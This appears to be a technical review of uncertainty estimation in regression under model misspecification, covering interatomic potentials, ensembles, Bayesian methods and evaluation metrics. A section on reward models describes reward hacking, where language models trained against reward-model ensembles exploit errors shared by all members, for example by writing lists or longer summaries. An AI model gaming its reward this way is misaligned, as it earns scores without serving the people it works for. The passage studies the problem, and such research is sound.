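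The flow has the best loss on every task with two groups or real images, but the worst on the one-group task, where the fixed-variance Gaussian is correct and there are only 20 training points. A more flexible distribution needs more data, and it can be hard to tell when one is necessary. In the two-dimensional task, each coordinate looks Gaussian on its own, and the two groups appear only in a plot of both coordinates.

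Cervera and colleagues also trained Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of single values. When they combined these with the fixed-variance Gaussian, the estimated epistemic uncertainty vanished across the training range. The 1,000 training points had determined the mean, so there was little left to learn about the weights. But the estimate did not account for the possibility that a Gaussian was the wrong choice. According to *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022), most practitioners ignore misspecification in this way, and their epistemic estimates cover only the uncertainty about which member of the model class fits best.

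Smaller errors in shape do less harm. For example, the errors might follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian the model assumes. If the model has the correct variance, its 90% intervals contain 90.2% of targets, its 95% intervals 93.8% and its 99% intervals 97.4%. The problem is mainly in the widest intervals, which miss 2.6 times as many targets as they should. *Variational bagging* (2025) reports a similar shortfall for neural networks that assume Gaussian errors when the true errors are Laplace or Student-t, another heavy-tailed distribution. Their nominal 95% intervals contained about 93% of targets, although an approximation in the Bayesian fitting method caused some of the shortfall.

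Skewed errors can make a model overconfident in only one direction. If the errors follow an exponential distribution shifted to average zero, a 90% Gaussian interval contains 93% of targets. But the other 7% all lie above the interval, where only 5% should be.

### Regression with almost no noise

Computer simulations give some of the clearest examples of bias, because their results contain almost no noise. Materials scientists often calculate the energy of a group of atoms with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that is accurate but slow. They then fit a faster model, called an interatomic potential, to thousands of these results. Repeating a DFT calculation gives nearly the same answer, so with enough training data the potential's errors come almost entirely from its inability to match all the results at once.

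In *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, Swinburne and Perez (2024) show why standard Bayesian regression fails here. They treat the variance as a known property of the simulation instead of fitting it to the residuals, so it does not increase to account for the model's bias. In the parabola example, setting the variance to the true noise variance of 0.01 produces 90% intervals that contain only about 31% of targets. Bayesian regression also includes uncertainty about the parameters, but with 10,000 training points this contributes a standard deviation of only 0.002 at x = 1, where the line is off by 0.67.

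The failure gets worse as the noise shrinks. Bias adds its square, divided by twice the noise variance, to the negative log-likelihood. In the example, this term averages 4.4 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and would average 444 with 0.01. Swinburne and Perez derive more generally that, with unlimited data, the loss grows as the inverse square of the noise level. When they fitted a quadratic to 100 points on a sine curve, even the three-standard-deviation Bayesian band, with nominal coverage of 99.7%, was much too narrow.

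Fitting the variance to the residuals would correct the estimated size of the errors for individual energies, but researchers usually want other properties, such as the energy needed to create a defect in a crystal. This is the difference between the energies of two very similar structures, and the errors in those energies partly cancel. Swinburne and Perez point out that separate error estimates for the two structures would greatly overstate the error in the difference. Estimating uncertainty in the parameters avoids this, because each set of parameters predicts both energies.

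Their solution, called POPS (pointwise optimal parameter sets), finds the parameters that match each training point exactly with the smallest increase in average loss. In a noise-free version of the parabola example, the lowest-loss line through (1, 1) is 0.5 + 0.5x, and the one through (0, 0) is flat at 0. Repeating this for every point gives intercepts from 0 to 0.5 and slopes from −0.5 to 0.5. POPS treats all combinations in this box as equally likely, and the box does not shrink with more data. Predictions at x = 1 range from −0.5 to 1, so they just reach the true value, and across all inputs the predictions contain the whole parabola.

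*Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) tested POPS on a tungsten potential with 1,596 parameters. The share of held-out values outside the range of POPS predictions fell from 2% to 0.2% as the training set grew, and POPS overestimated the average error by 23%. The paper then tested properties that were not in the training data, including those of different crystal structures, defects and surfaces. The range over 500 sampled potentials contained the DFT value for every such property, but this is a weak test when the ranges are wide. For one type of defect, the error was 0.76 electronvolts (eV) and the range spanned more than 5 eV. The standard deviation of the sampled predictions is more informative. It was about the same size as the typical error for these defects, but about four times too large for surfaces.

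In *Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials*, Kermode (2026) compared POPS with other methods on two silicon potentials, with 223 and 5,476 parameters. The Bayesian posterior was still overconfident after Kermode rescaled it to match held-out errors. Its 90% regions for the force on each atom contained the true force for 72% of atoms with the smaller potential and 60% with the larger one. A single scale factor could not correct this because the posterior put too much uncertainty on some atoms and too little on others. The POPS regions contained the true force for 95% of atoms with the smaller potential and 84% with the larger one. Kermode's own method measures how much the fit changes when one training configuration (a set of atoms with its DFT results) is left out, then scales the result using held-out data. Its regions contained the true force for 87% and 90% of atoms,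 respectively.

All of these methods missed one large error. Both potentials underestimated the energy needed to create three types of interstitial (an extra atom squeezed into a crystal). The smaller potential was too low by 1.2 to 1.7 eV and the larger one by 0.4 to 0.6 eV, outside the 95% intervals of every method. All the training examples with interstitials were snapshots of hot, vibrating crystals, but the test used atoms at rest. Over the hot snapshots, the errors averaged close to zero. Leaving out one snapshot barely changed the fit because the others shared its bias.

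The training residuals grew as the snapshots became cooler. Kermode extrapolated this trend to atoms at rest and estimated errors of 1.58 eV for the smaller potential and 0.38 eV for the larger one, close to the actual values. Including these estimates in the uncertainty brought interval coverage close to nominal, but Kermode devised this correction after seeing the test results. The correction also required knowing that temperature was the relevant difference between the training examples and the test.

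## Do ensembles and Bayesian methods detect model bias?

Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several models that all fit the training data. If the predictions differ widely, most of them must be wrong. But the models usually share an architecture, a training set and a form of regularization, and errors from these sources can shift all the predictions the same way without making them differ.

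### How the methods produce an estimate

A deep ensemble often has five networks, and each outputs its own mean and variance.

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its weights and uses the training data to update it to a posterior, which favors weights that fit the data. Drawing many sets of weights from the posterior gives many predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that the exact posterior can be computed only for the simplest networks, so people approximate it. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, the Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on the best-fitting weights, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples using a slow simulation.

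Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. If it is left on at prediction time, each pass gives a slightly different prediction. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this approximates a Bayesian neural network.

Evidential regression, which Alexander Amini and colleagues proposed in 2020, needs only one pass through one network. The network outputs four numbers that define a distribution over the possible means and variances of the target. One of them, ν, acts like a count of the observations behind the predicted mean. The epistemic uncertainty estimate is the estimated noise variance divided by ν, so a noise variance of 36 and ν = 9 give an estimate of 4. According to Jiménez and colleagues, earlier analyses found that these estimates depend so strongly on a regularization setting that they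 are meaningful only relative to one another.

### A shared error cancels

For methods that produce several predictions, the usual way to combine them is the law of total variance:

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

The average of the networks' predicted variances is the aleatoric estimate, and the variance of their predicted means is the epistemic estimate. Suppose five networks predict bone ages of 118, 119, 120, 121 and 122 months for the same X-ray, each with a variance of 36. The variance of the means is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2, so the total variance is 36 + 2 = 38.

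Now write the prediction of network k as

f_k = m + b + u_k

where m is the true conditional mean, b is the error that all the networks share, and u_k is the network's own deviation, which averages to zero over the ensemble. The average prediction is m + b. Subtracting it from f_k leaves u_k, so the variance of the means is the average of u_k², and b has dropped out.

If the true mean is 128 months and the noise variance is 36, as in the earlier example of a single biased network, the shared error b is −8. The expected squared error is again 100, but the total variance is only 38, and the 90% interval contains about 64% of targets, compared with 62% for the single network. If the true mean were 160 months, the epistemic estimate would still be 2.

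The straight line fitted to a parabola is an extreme case. Least squares has only one solution for a given training set, so every ensemble member trained on that set would be the same line. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be zero everywhere, including the ends of the range, where the line is off by 0.67.

### Bias that looks like noise

Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty. Two produce model bias, namely misspecification and the combination of finite data and regularization. Two others contribute to the scatter between trained models. These are data uncertainty, which arises because a different training set would have given a different model, and procedural uncertainty, which arises because a different random start would have done so. The fifth source is distribution shift. They argue that the standard methods omit both kinds of bias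 and usually part of the scatter.

They illustrate this with an artificial task from earlier work by Rossellini and colleagues. The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the target is

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise with variance x⁴

Between x = 0 and x = 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves, and the standard deviation of the noise never exceeds 0.16. From x = 0.4 to x = 1, the curve falls smoothly while the noise rises to a standard deviation of 1. Only about 18% of inputs are below 0.4, so a training set of 100 points has about 18 there, too few to trace the waves.

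A deep ensemble failed to fit much of the curve in this region. The networks' predicted variances were far above the true noise because they included the squared bias. The epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks made similar mistakes, and it fell further with more training data, even where the predictions remained wrong.

Jiménez and colleagues measured how much variance an ensemble should estimate by drawing 20 fresh training sets and training 10 networks on each from different random starts. The variance of these 200 predictions is the average variance among networks with the same training set, plus the variance between the averages for different training sets. A deep ensemble can estimate only the first part, since all its members train on the same data. Its estimates were well below the full variance and much closer to the first part.

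The table compares the average epistemic estimates with the average bias over the test inputs. The published estimates are variances, so the table shows their square roots, which are in the same units as the bias.

| Method | Estimate, 100 points | Bias, 100 points | Estimate, 500 points | Bias, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
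| Evidential regression | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Variational inference | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Laplace approximation | 2.05 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1.46 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 200 reference networks | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The bias is smaller in the last row, probably because averaging over 20 training sets removes scatter that remains in the other rows. So scatter matters more than bias on this task when both are averaged over all inputs. The bias is concentrated in the wavy region.

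Jiménez and colleagues write that every method's estimates fall below the reference scatter, but the averages they report show this for only some methods. With 100 points, the three Bayesian approximations in the table are above it, two of them by a factor of seven or more. They attribute these large values to a failure to learn the function and report that the epistemic estimates were largely uncorrelated with the bias, so the large values don't show that the methods detected it. Evidential regression also estimated the noise poorly. Its predicted noise level was off by 0.75 on average with 100 points and by 0.97 with 500, while the ensemble's error fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

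The paper repeated the comparison on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of the trip time. It divided the trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each. The predictions of these 500 networks had an average variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from differences between networks trained on the same set. A deep ensemble's epistemic estimate averaged 0.0083, so it missed about a third of the total variance. It is unclear how often the estimate was too low, because the paper gives about 80% of trips in the text but 30% in a figure caption.

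The total variance can still be about right when the split is wrong, since the aleatoric estimate may have absorbed the bias. A wrong split does harm when a system uses only the epistemic part. For example, the system that estimates age from collarbone scans refers the cases where its networks' predictions differ most. If all its networks make the same error on a scan, the system will give an answer, even if their predicted variances are large.

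### Bayesian regression with the wrong noise model

A Bayesian posterior can also be overconfident when the model is wrong only about the noise. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) showed this with ordinary linear regression. The true target was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The candidate models used from 0 to 50 inputs, and all assumed constant noise variance.

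In one version of the experiment, this assumption was correct and the noise variance was 1/40. In the other, each data point had a 50% chance of being "easy", with every input and the target exactly zero. The remaining points had a noise variance of 1/20, so the average was still 1/40. The easy points lie exactly on the true regression line and look harmless. In both versions, the best available model uses the four relevant inputs and a variance of 1/40, and it correctly predicts its own average squared error.

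Grünwald and van Ommen measured overconfidence with a "self-confidence ratio":

self-confidence ratio = actual expected squared error / squared error expected under the model's own predictive distribution

A ratio above 1 means the model is overconfident. Regier used a similar ratio to test cross-fitting, but this one averages the errors and the variances separately before dividing.

When the noise assumption was correct, standard Bayesian inference performed very well. When the data included the easy points, the posterior favored models with more inputs as the sample grew. Its predictions became poor, and its predicted errors were smaller than its actual errors. It recovered only with very large samples, and needed even more data when the candidate models could use up to 100 inputs.

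They trace the failure to the way Bayesian prediction averages over models. At an easy point, every input is zero, so models with different weights make nearly the same prediction, while elsewhere their predictions differ. Averaging many complicated models therefore gives a small variance at the easy points and a larger one elsewhere, which resembles the true noise more closely than any single candidate can. This improves the likelihood, so the posterior favors the complicated models even though they predict the target less accurately.

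Their repair, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior. Standard Bayesian inference uses η = 1, and at η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. In a version of the experiment with polynomials and 100 data points, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4, which gives the data roughly the weight of 40 points.

SafeBayes chooses η by going through the data in order. For each candidate value, it computes the posterior from the points so far and scores its prediction of the next point. The score is the average log loss of individual models drawn from the posterior, instead of the log loss of their averaged prediction, so it does not reward an average that fits well only because the models disagree. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion, which scores the averaged prediction, gave values close to 1 and did not help.

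With the easy points, SafeBayes was far more accurate than standard Bayesian inference and estimated its own errors better. When the noise assumption was correct, it was only slightly worse. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose a particularly nasty example and that whether similar failures occur in real data needs further study. Their models are also linear, so the result shows that a Bayesian posterior can fail this way, but not how often this happens in neural networks. SafeBayes also does not measure model bias. It stops the posterior from concentrating on bad models, but it does not remove a bias that every candidate model shares.

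### Reward models

A reward model is a regressor that scores a language model's response by how much people would like it. Developers train it on pairs of responses, using people's judgments of which one they prefer. They then use the scores to pick the best of several responses, or to train the language model further. Both uses favor responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. If several reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should reduce this problem.

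Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?*, using models that are small and old by current standards. For each combination of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained networks five times each. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores differed more on responses that a language model had produced to score highly on one of them. The scores differed most between models from different pretraining runs.

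One experiment used reward models to pick summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger reward model judged them against the original language model's summaries. The summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Those picked by an ensemble of five reward models won 87.3% of the time when the models differed only in fine-tuning, and 90% when they had different pretraining.

Some errors remained in every ensemble. When the ensembles were used to train a language model to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length, but language models trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers. All members of the ensembles gave these changes higher scores. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from their mean penalizes only disagreement, so it cannot correct errors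 that all members share, and it usually did no better than the plain mean.

Later work has reduced the compute that ensembles need, sometimes by having the members share more of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one Gemma-2B language model and differ only in a final layer of 2,048 parameters each. It concludes that their disagreement reflects meaningful differences in learned preferences. It may, but any mistake caused by how the shared network represents a response can affect all ten scores.

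Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. In the simplest case, each of J scores has a shared error c and an independent error u of its own, both of which vary from response to response. Then

variance of the ensemble's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

If the shared and independent errors each have a variance of 4, an ensemble of five models has an error variance of 4.8 and an expected disagreement of 3.2. With 100 models, the values are 4.04 and 3.96. Adding the 95 models almost eliminates the independent errors from the ensemble's average but does not reduce the shared error, and the disagreement contains no information about the shared error.

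They also prove that no other calculation with the scores could reveal the shared error. If the true quality of each response were higher by some amount h, which can differ between responses, and every model's error were lower by the same h, the scores would not change, so they cannot distinguish the two cases. Likewise, five bone-age predictions around 120 months are equally compatible with a true mean of 120 months and one of 128.

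Finding the shared error therefore requires outside information or a further assumption. Researchers often treat a stronger model's scores as the truth, but then that model's errors look the same as an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measurements with independent errors solve this problem, because only the ensemble's errors appear in both comparisons.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study ensembles of reward models drawn independently from the same training procedure. They prove that as the ensemble grows, a language model optimized for the ensemble's average approaches the one that the procedure's average reward model would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n reward models. The result is ideal if the average reward model is correct, but the language model learns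 any bias that the average has. They ran no experiments with ensembles.

In some cases, logic can supply the outside information. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) checks how two models judge both a claim and its negation. If both models accept both statements, they must share at least one error. Without using any labels, this check gave a lower bound on shared error that was above zero for most pairs of models. It cannot detect errors that are logically consistent, such as those of an ensemble that overestimates every child's bone age by six months.

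### Why ensembles still help

Ensembles are still useful. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard in deep learning because they beat approximate Bayesian methods in several independent benchmarks, including tests with shifted images. This is probably because networks trained from different random starts find quite different solutions, while variational inference and dropout tend to stay close to one solution. Most of their survey is about classification. They also caution that the advantage shrinks when the individual networks are well calibrated, and that other researchers have achieved much of the benefit with less computation.

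Averaging M networks with independent deviations divides the variance of those deviations by M, so an ensemble should predict better than a single network even if the error the networks share stays the same. Disagreement among the networks can also rank inputs usefully if the networks often disagree where they are biased. Whether they do depends on the data and has to be tested.

Another reply is that these methods were never meant to measure bias. Gillis and Trappenberg define epistemic uncertainty as ignorance of the true model parameters, which vanishes with unlimited data. They describe the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a modelling convention. Under their definition, an epistemic estimate of zero can be correct for an ensemble whose members agree on a biased prediction. But this does not help a doctor who needs to know whether a bone age estimate is reliable, because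 the error is the same whichever definition is used. Someone who uses the narrower definition has to account for bias elsewhere, for example in the predicted variance.

### Estimating the error from repeated measurements

Some methods try to measure directly what a model has not learned. In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) use two independent measurements of the target for each input. They train a network to predict the first measurement from the input, and the second from the input and the first measurement together. If the network has learned the true distribution for an input, its prediction of the second measurement should not depend on the first. If it does, the network's original prediction was missing something about that input.

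Suppose a network cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of X-ray, with true mean bone ages of 112 and 128 months. Readings of either kind have a noise variance of 36. The network predicts 120 months for both, with a variance of 36 + 64 = 100. If one radiologist reads an X-ray as 132 months, it is almost certainly of the kind with a mean of 128, so the best prediction for a second radiologist's reading rises from 120 to about 128. Over many X-rays, the covariance between the two readings is 64, the squared bias. If all the members of an ensemble confused the two kinds in this way, they would all predict 120 months, and the ensemble's epistemic estimate would be zero.

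Foglia and colleagues prove that this covariance equals the variance of the true means among inputs that the network cannot distinguish. The proof assumes that the network is calibrated, meaning that its predictive distribution equals the average of the true distributions over those inputs. An overconfident network, or one whose predictions are eight months too low for every child, fails this condition and would need recalibration first. The proof also requires independent measurements. If the second radiologist has seen the first one's report, the covariance will be too large. If a single measurement per input is used twice, the method returns the total variance, which is 100 in this example.

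The experiments use data that scientists already collect repeatedly. In one, a network was trained on wind-tunnel measurements of the forces on a wing section at four air speeds, then tested at a lower speed. The share of variance that the network explained fell from 99% to 83%, and the average covariance rose thirteenfold, although it varied a lot between runs. In another, which used recordings of drone propellers, one propeller type at a time was left out of the training data. The covariance rose by 49% for three-bladed propellers, which fall between the types in the training data, and by 139% for two-bladed ones, which don't. The network's errors were also larger for the two-bladed propellers. These results are averages over whole test sets, so they do not show how well the covariance ranks individual predictions. There is also no theoretical guarantee for inputs unlike the training data.

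Most datasets have only one target per input. For these, Jiménez and colleagues recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove. The lower bound is a rule of thumb, since the Laplace and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo estimates in their experiment were far too high. It suits deep ensembles better, because their estimates omit the error that all members share and part of the scatter. A selective prediction system can therefore treat strong disagreement between members as a reason to refer a case, but weak disagreement is not enough reason to answer.

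## Which measures reveal overconfidence, and which miss it?

Most measures of uncertainty estimates detect either scale errors or ranking errors, but not both. The example below shows this with three models that make the same five bone-age predictions. Their errors (true age minus predicted age, in months) are therefore the same, and only their predicted standard deviations differ.

| X-ray | Error | Original | Halved | Constant |
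|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 3 | +6 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | −15 | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| 5 | +18 | 15 | 7.5 | 12 |

For every X-ray, the halved model predicts half the original's standard deviation and therefore a quarter of its variance. Five cases are far too few for a real evaluation, but they make the calculations easy to check.

| Measure | Original | Halved | Constant |
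|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 80% intervals | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Average interval width (months) | 22.6 | 11.3 | 30.8 |
| Quantile calibration error | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 3.49 | 4.22 | 3.82 |
| Continuous ranked probability score (months) | 5.69 | 6.65 | 6.30 |
| Area under risk-acceptance curve | 43.4 | 43.4 | 120.4 |

Only the area has the same value for the original and halved models. The first and third rows do not distinguish the original from the constant model.

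### Coverage and calibration

An 80% Gaussian interval extends 1.282 standard deviations on either side of the prediction. For the fourth X-ray, the original model's interval extends 12.8 months each way, but the error is 15 months, so the target falls outside. The model's other four intervals contain their targets, so its coverage is 80%. The halved model's intervals contain only the first target, so its coverage is 20%. Width matters too, because widening any model's intervals can raise its coverage. The constant model also has 80% coverage, but its intervals are on average 36% wider than the original's.

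Coverage checks one probability level at a time. Quantile calibration checks many, using the position of each target in its own predictive distribution. Let Z be the probability that the model assigns to values below the true one. If the model is calibrated, 20% of the Z values are below 0.2, 40% are below 0.4, and so on. With M levels α₁, …, α_M,

quantile calibration error = (1/M) × sum of |α_j − share of Z values up to α_j|

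The original model's Z values are 0.58, 0.25, 0.77, 0.07 and 0.88. One falls in each fifth of the range, so the error at the levels 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 is zero. The halved model's values are 0.66, 0.09, 0.93, 0.001 and 0.99. They crowd towards the ends, as is typical of overconfidence. The error has no sign, so a plot of the Z values is needed to tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, then the largest study of its kind, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023) applied this measure to networks trained on 57 tabular datasets of 135 to 50,000 examples each. For networks that output a mixture of Gaussians, calibration error was generally high but varied a lot between datasets. After correcting for the number of tests, they rejected the hypothesis of perfect calibration for 11 of the 57 datasets. But they also write that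 most datasets had a p-value of zero, which would imply many more rejections, so it is unclear how common miscalibration was.

### Scores for the whole distribution

The negative log-likelihood and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are proper scoring rules, so a model gets its best expected score by predicting the true distribution. For a Gaussian, the negative log-likelihood is the training loss given earlier, ½ log v + (y − f)² / (2v), plus the constant ½ log 2π.

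Halving the standard deviations lowers the average of the first term by 0.69 but raises the average of the second by 1.42, a net increase of 0.73. Small errors in scale have much less effect. Shrinking correct standard deviations by 10% raises the expected score by only 0.012, although the coverage of 90% intervals falls to 86%.

CRPS compares the model's cumulative distribution F with a step from 0 to 1 at the true value. It is the integral of the squared difference between the two. For a Gaussian with standard deviation s, writing z for the error divided by s,

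CRPS = s × [z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. As s shrinks to zero, CRPS approaches the absolute error, which averages 8.8 months for these five cases. The negative log-likelihood grows without limit. CRPS is therefore a poor alarm for collapsed variances, since even a model that claims complete certainty scores only 8.8, compared with 5.69 for the original.

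Both scores combine scale, ranking and accuracy in one number. The constant model does better on both than the halved model, although the halved model puts the X-rays in exactly the right order and the constant model does not order them at all.

### The risk-acceptance curve

The risk-acceptance curve measures ranking alone. The system answers the least uncertain case first, then the next, and so on, and the curve plots the selective risk, here the mean squared error of the answered cases, against the acceptance rate. For the original model, this error is 1 after one answer, then 8.5, 17.7, 69.5 and 120.4. The area under the curve is the average of these five values, 43.4.

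*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites this area as a weighted average of the individual losses. With five cases, the weights are 2.28, 1.28, 0.78, 0.45 and 0.20, from the first case answered to the last. An error on the most confident prediction counts more than eleven times as much as the same error on the least confident one. The weights depend only on the order of the cases, so any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as halving them or taking their logarithm, leaves the curve unchanged.

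The halved model therefore has the same curve as the original. The errors increase in the same order as the standard deviations, so no other order could give a smaller area. However, the halved model's 80% intervals contain only one target in five.

The constant model gives every case the same score. If we average over random orderings of the tied cases, as *ShiftGuard* (2026) does for image classifiers, the expected selective risk is 120.4 at every acceptance rate. The curve is flat, so declining cases does not improve the remaining answers, even though the average interval coverage is correct. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that, for classifiers too, rescaling can change calibration without changing the curve, and a constant score can be calibrated but useless for rejection.

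*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that the area also depends on how accurate the predictions are. A more accurate network can have a smaller area despite a worse ranking. The area under the sparsification error (AUSE) partly corrects for this. A sparsification curve shows how the mean absolute error changes as the most uncertain cases are removed. AUSE is the area between this curve and the curve for the best possible order, in which the largest errors are removed first, divided by the overall mean absolute error. It is 0 for the original and halved models and about 0.49 for the constant one.

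### Comparisons between measures

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, compared AUSE, negative log-likelihood and a quantile calibration error based on squared differences. They generated four datasets, trained a deep ensemble on 100,000 points from each, and scored both the ensemble and the true distribution. Each cell gives the ensemble's value first, then the true distribution's.

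| Dataset | AUSE | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.592 / 0.592 | 0.0023 / 0.0003 | −0.88 / −0.90 |
| Varying noise | 0.233 / 0.231 | 0.0001 / 0.0001 | −0.11 / −0.15 |
| Two groups of targets | 0.007 / 0.518 | 0.0229 / 0.0001 | 0.81 / −0.79 |
| Gap in the training inputs | 0.602 / 0.545 | 0.0145 / 0.0001 | 36.4 / −1.59 |

A good model can have a high AUSE. When the noise is constant, even the true distribution does, because no uncertainty score can predict which errors will be large.

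The measures differ most on the data with two groups of targets, at 0.5 plus or minus cos(2πx) with a little noise. The ensemble predicts the midpoint, 0.5, with a standard deviation close to the distance between the midpoint and either group. That distance is also roughly the size of the error, so ranking the predictions by uncertainty nearly matches ranking them by error. The calibration error and the likelihood penalize the ensemble because its predicted distribution has the wrong shape. AUSE is the more relevant measure for a system that only has to withhold its worst predictions.

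In the last dataset, the test inputs include a region missing from the training data. The predictions are severely overconfident, and their likelihood is extremely poor. But AUSE, which measures how well the uncertainty estimates rank the errors, is only slightly worse than for the true distribution.

Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues recommend the calibration error as the most stable and interpretable measure, though they acknowledge that it does not show how wrong a prediction may be. They advise against Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and absolute error, because it was unstable on small test sets and approached zero as the test set grew. But the correlation of −0.04 they report for the ensemble on the two groups is incompatible with its almost perfect AUSE there. If uncertainty ranks predictions in nearly the same order as their errors, the rank correlation must be near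 1. They probably miscalculated the correlations, so these results are no reason to reject rank correlation as a measure.

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, compared a larger set of measures, using deep ensembles trained on 16 real and 10 noise-free synthetic datasets. They ranked the datasets by each measure and checked whether the rankings agreed. The measures fell into two groups, one containing the likelihood, CRPS and root mean squared error, and the other containing measures that count how many targets fall within stated limits. On real data, some correlations between the groups were negative, and one dataset ranked among the best by the first group but worst by the second. Some disagreement is expected, because the first group largely measures how hard a target is to predict, and a model can be well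 calibrated on a hard target.

Disagreement between measures matters more when researchers evaluate recalibration. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods to the real-data models. For nearly every combination of method and dataset, at least one measure improved by more than 3% and another worsened by more than 3%. The same recalibration can therefore look like a success or a failure if researchers report only one measure.

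They then simulated predictions with known standard deviations and damaged them in four ways. When they multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9, the counting measures almost always detected the damage, while the likelihood and CRPS usually changed by less than 3%, consistent with the small expected change of 0.012. When they multiplied the predicted means by 0.9 instead, CRPS often improved, which they count as a mistake. But they had created the predictions by adding noise to the true targets, and shrinking such predictions can make them more accurate, so the improvement in CRPS may have been correct.

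The most realistic test distorted the means and standard deviations by different amounts across the data. The counting measures wrongly showed an improvement on about half of the datasets, while the likelihood and three other measures reliably detected the damage. The coverage width-based criterion was the most consistent. It multiplies the interval width by a penalty that grows exponentially when coverage is too low, but it checks only one probability level and depends on an arbitrary constant. The uncertainty calibration error sorts the cases into bins by predicted variance and compares the average variance in each bin with the mean squared error.

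The third was the expected normalized calibration error (ENCE), which Wibbeke and colleagues recommend overall. It sorts the cases into bins by predicted standard deviation. In each bin it compares the root mean squared error (RMSE) with the root of the mean predicted variance (RMV):

ENCE = average over bins of |RMV − RMSE| / RMV

If a model is otherwise correct but understates every variance by a factor of four, the RMSE in each bin is twice the RMV, and ENCE is 1. Underconfidence can add at most 1 per bin to ENCE, but overconfidence can raise it without limit. ENCE was less reliable on small datasets, and on the noise-free synthetic data it ranked the datasets in roughly the opposite order to most other measures.

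### Scoring the decision itself

Whether the halved or the constant model is better depends on how the hospital decides which X-rays to refer. If it refers two of the five, the halved model refers the right two and has a selective risk of 17.7, while the constant model's expected risk is 120.4. If it instead sets a penalty of 81 per referral and refers only cases whose predicted variance exceeds 81, the halved model answers every case, at an average loss of 120.4, while the constant model refers every case, at a loss of 81. The original model answers three and refers two, for an average loss of (1 + 16 + 36 + 81 + 81) / 5 = 43.

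Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask which measures agree with such losses. For an abstention penalty λ, they use the same loss as in the hospital example:

loss at λ = average of [(y − f)² if v ≤ λ, otherwise λ]

The designer of a general benchmark doesn't know which penalty a future user will face, so it makes sense to consider all penalties together. A measure is decision-aligned if, for some fixed weighting of the penalties, it always ranks two sets of predictions in the same order as the weighted average loss does, and ties them whenever their average losses tie.

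They prove that neither calibration error nor the area under the retention curve, their name for the risk-acceptance curve, is decision-aligned in this sense. The loss at λ is an average over cases, and each case's contribution depends only on its own prediction and target, so whether changing one prediction lowers the loss cannot depend on the other predictions. The effect of a change on calibration error can depend on them. If ten 90% intervals contain all ten targets, narrowing one so that it misses its target brings coverage to the correct 90%. If they contain only nine, the same change lowers coverage to 80%.

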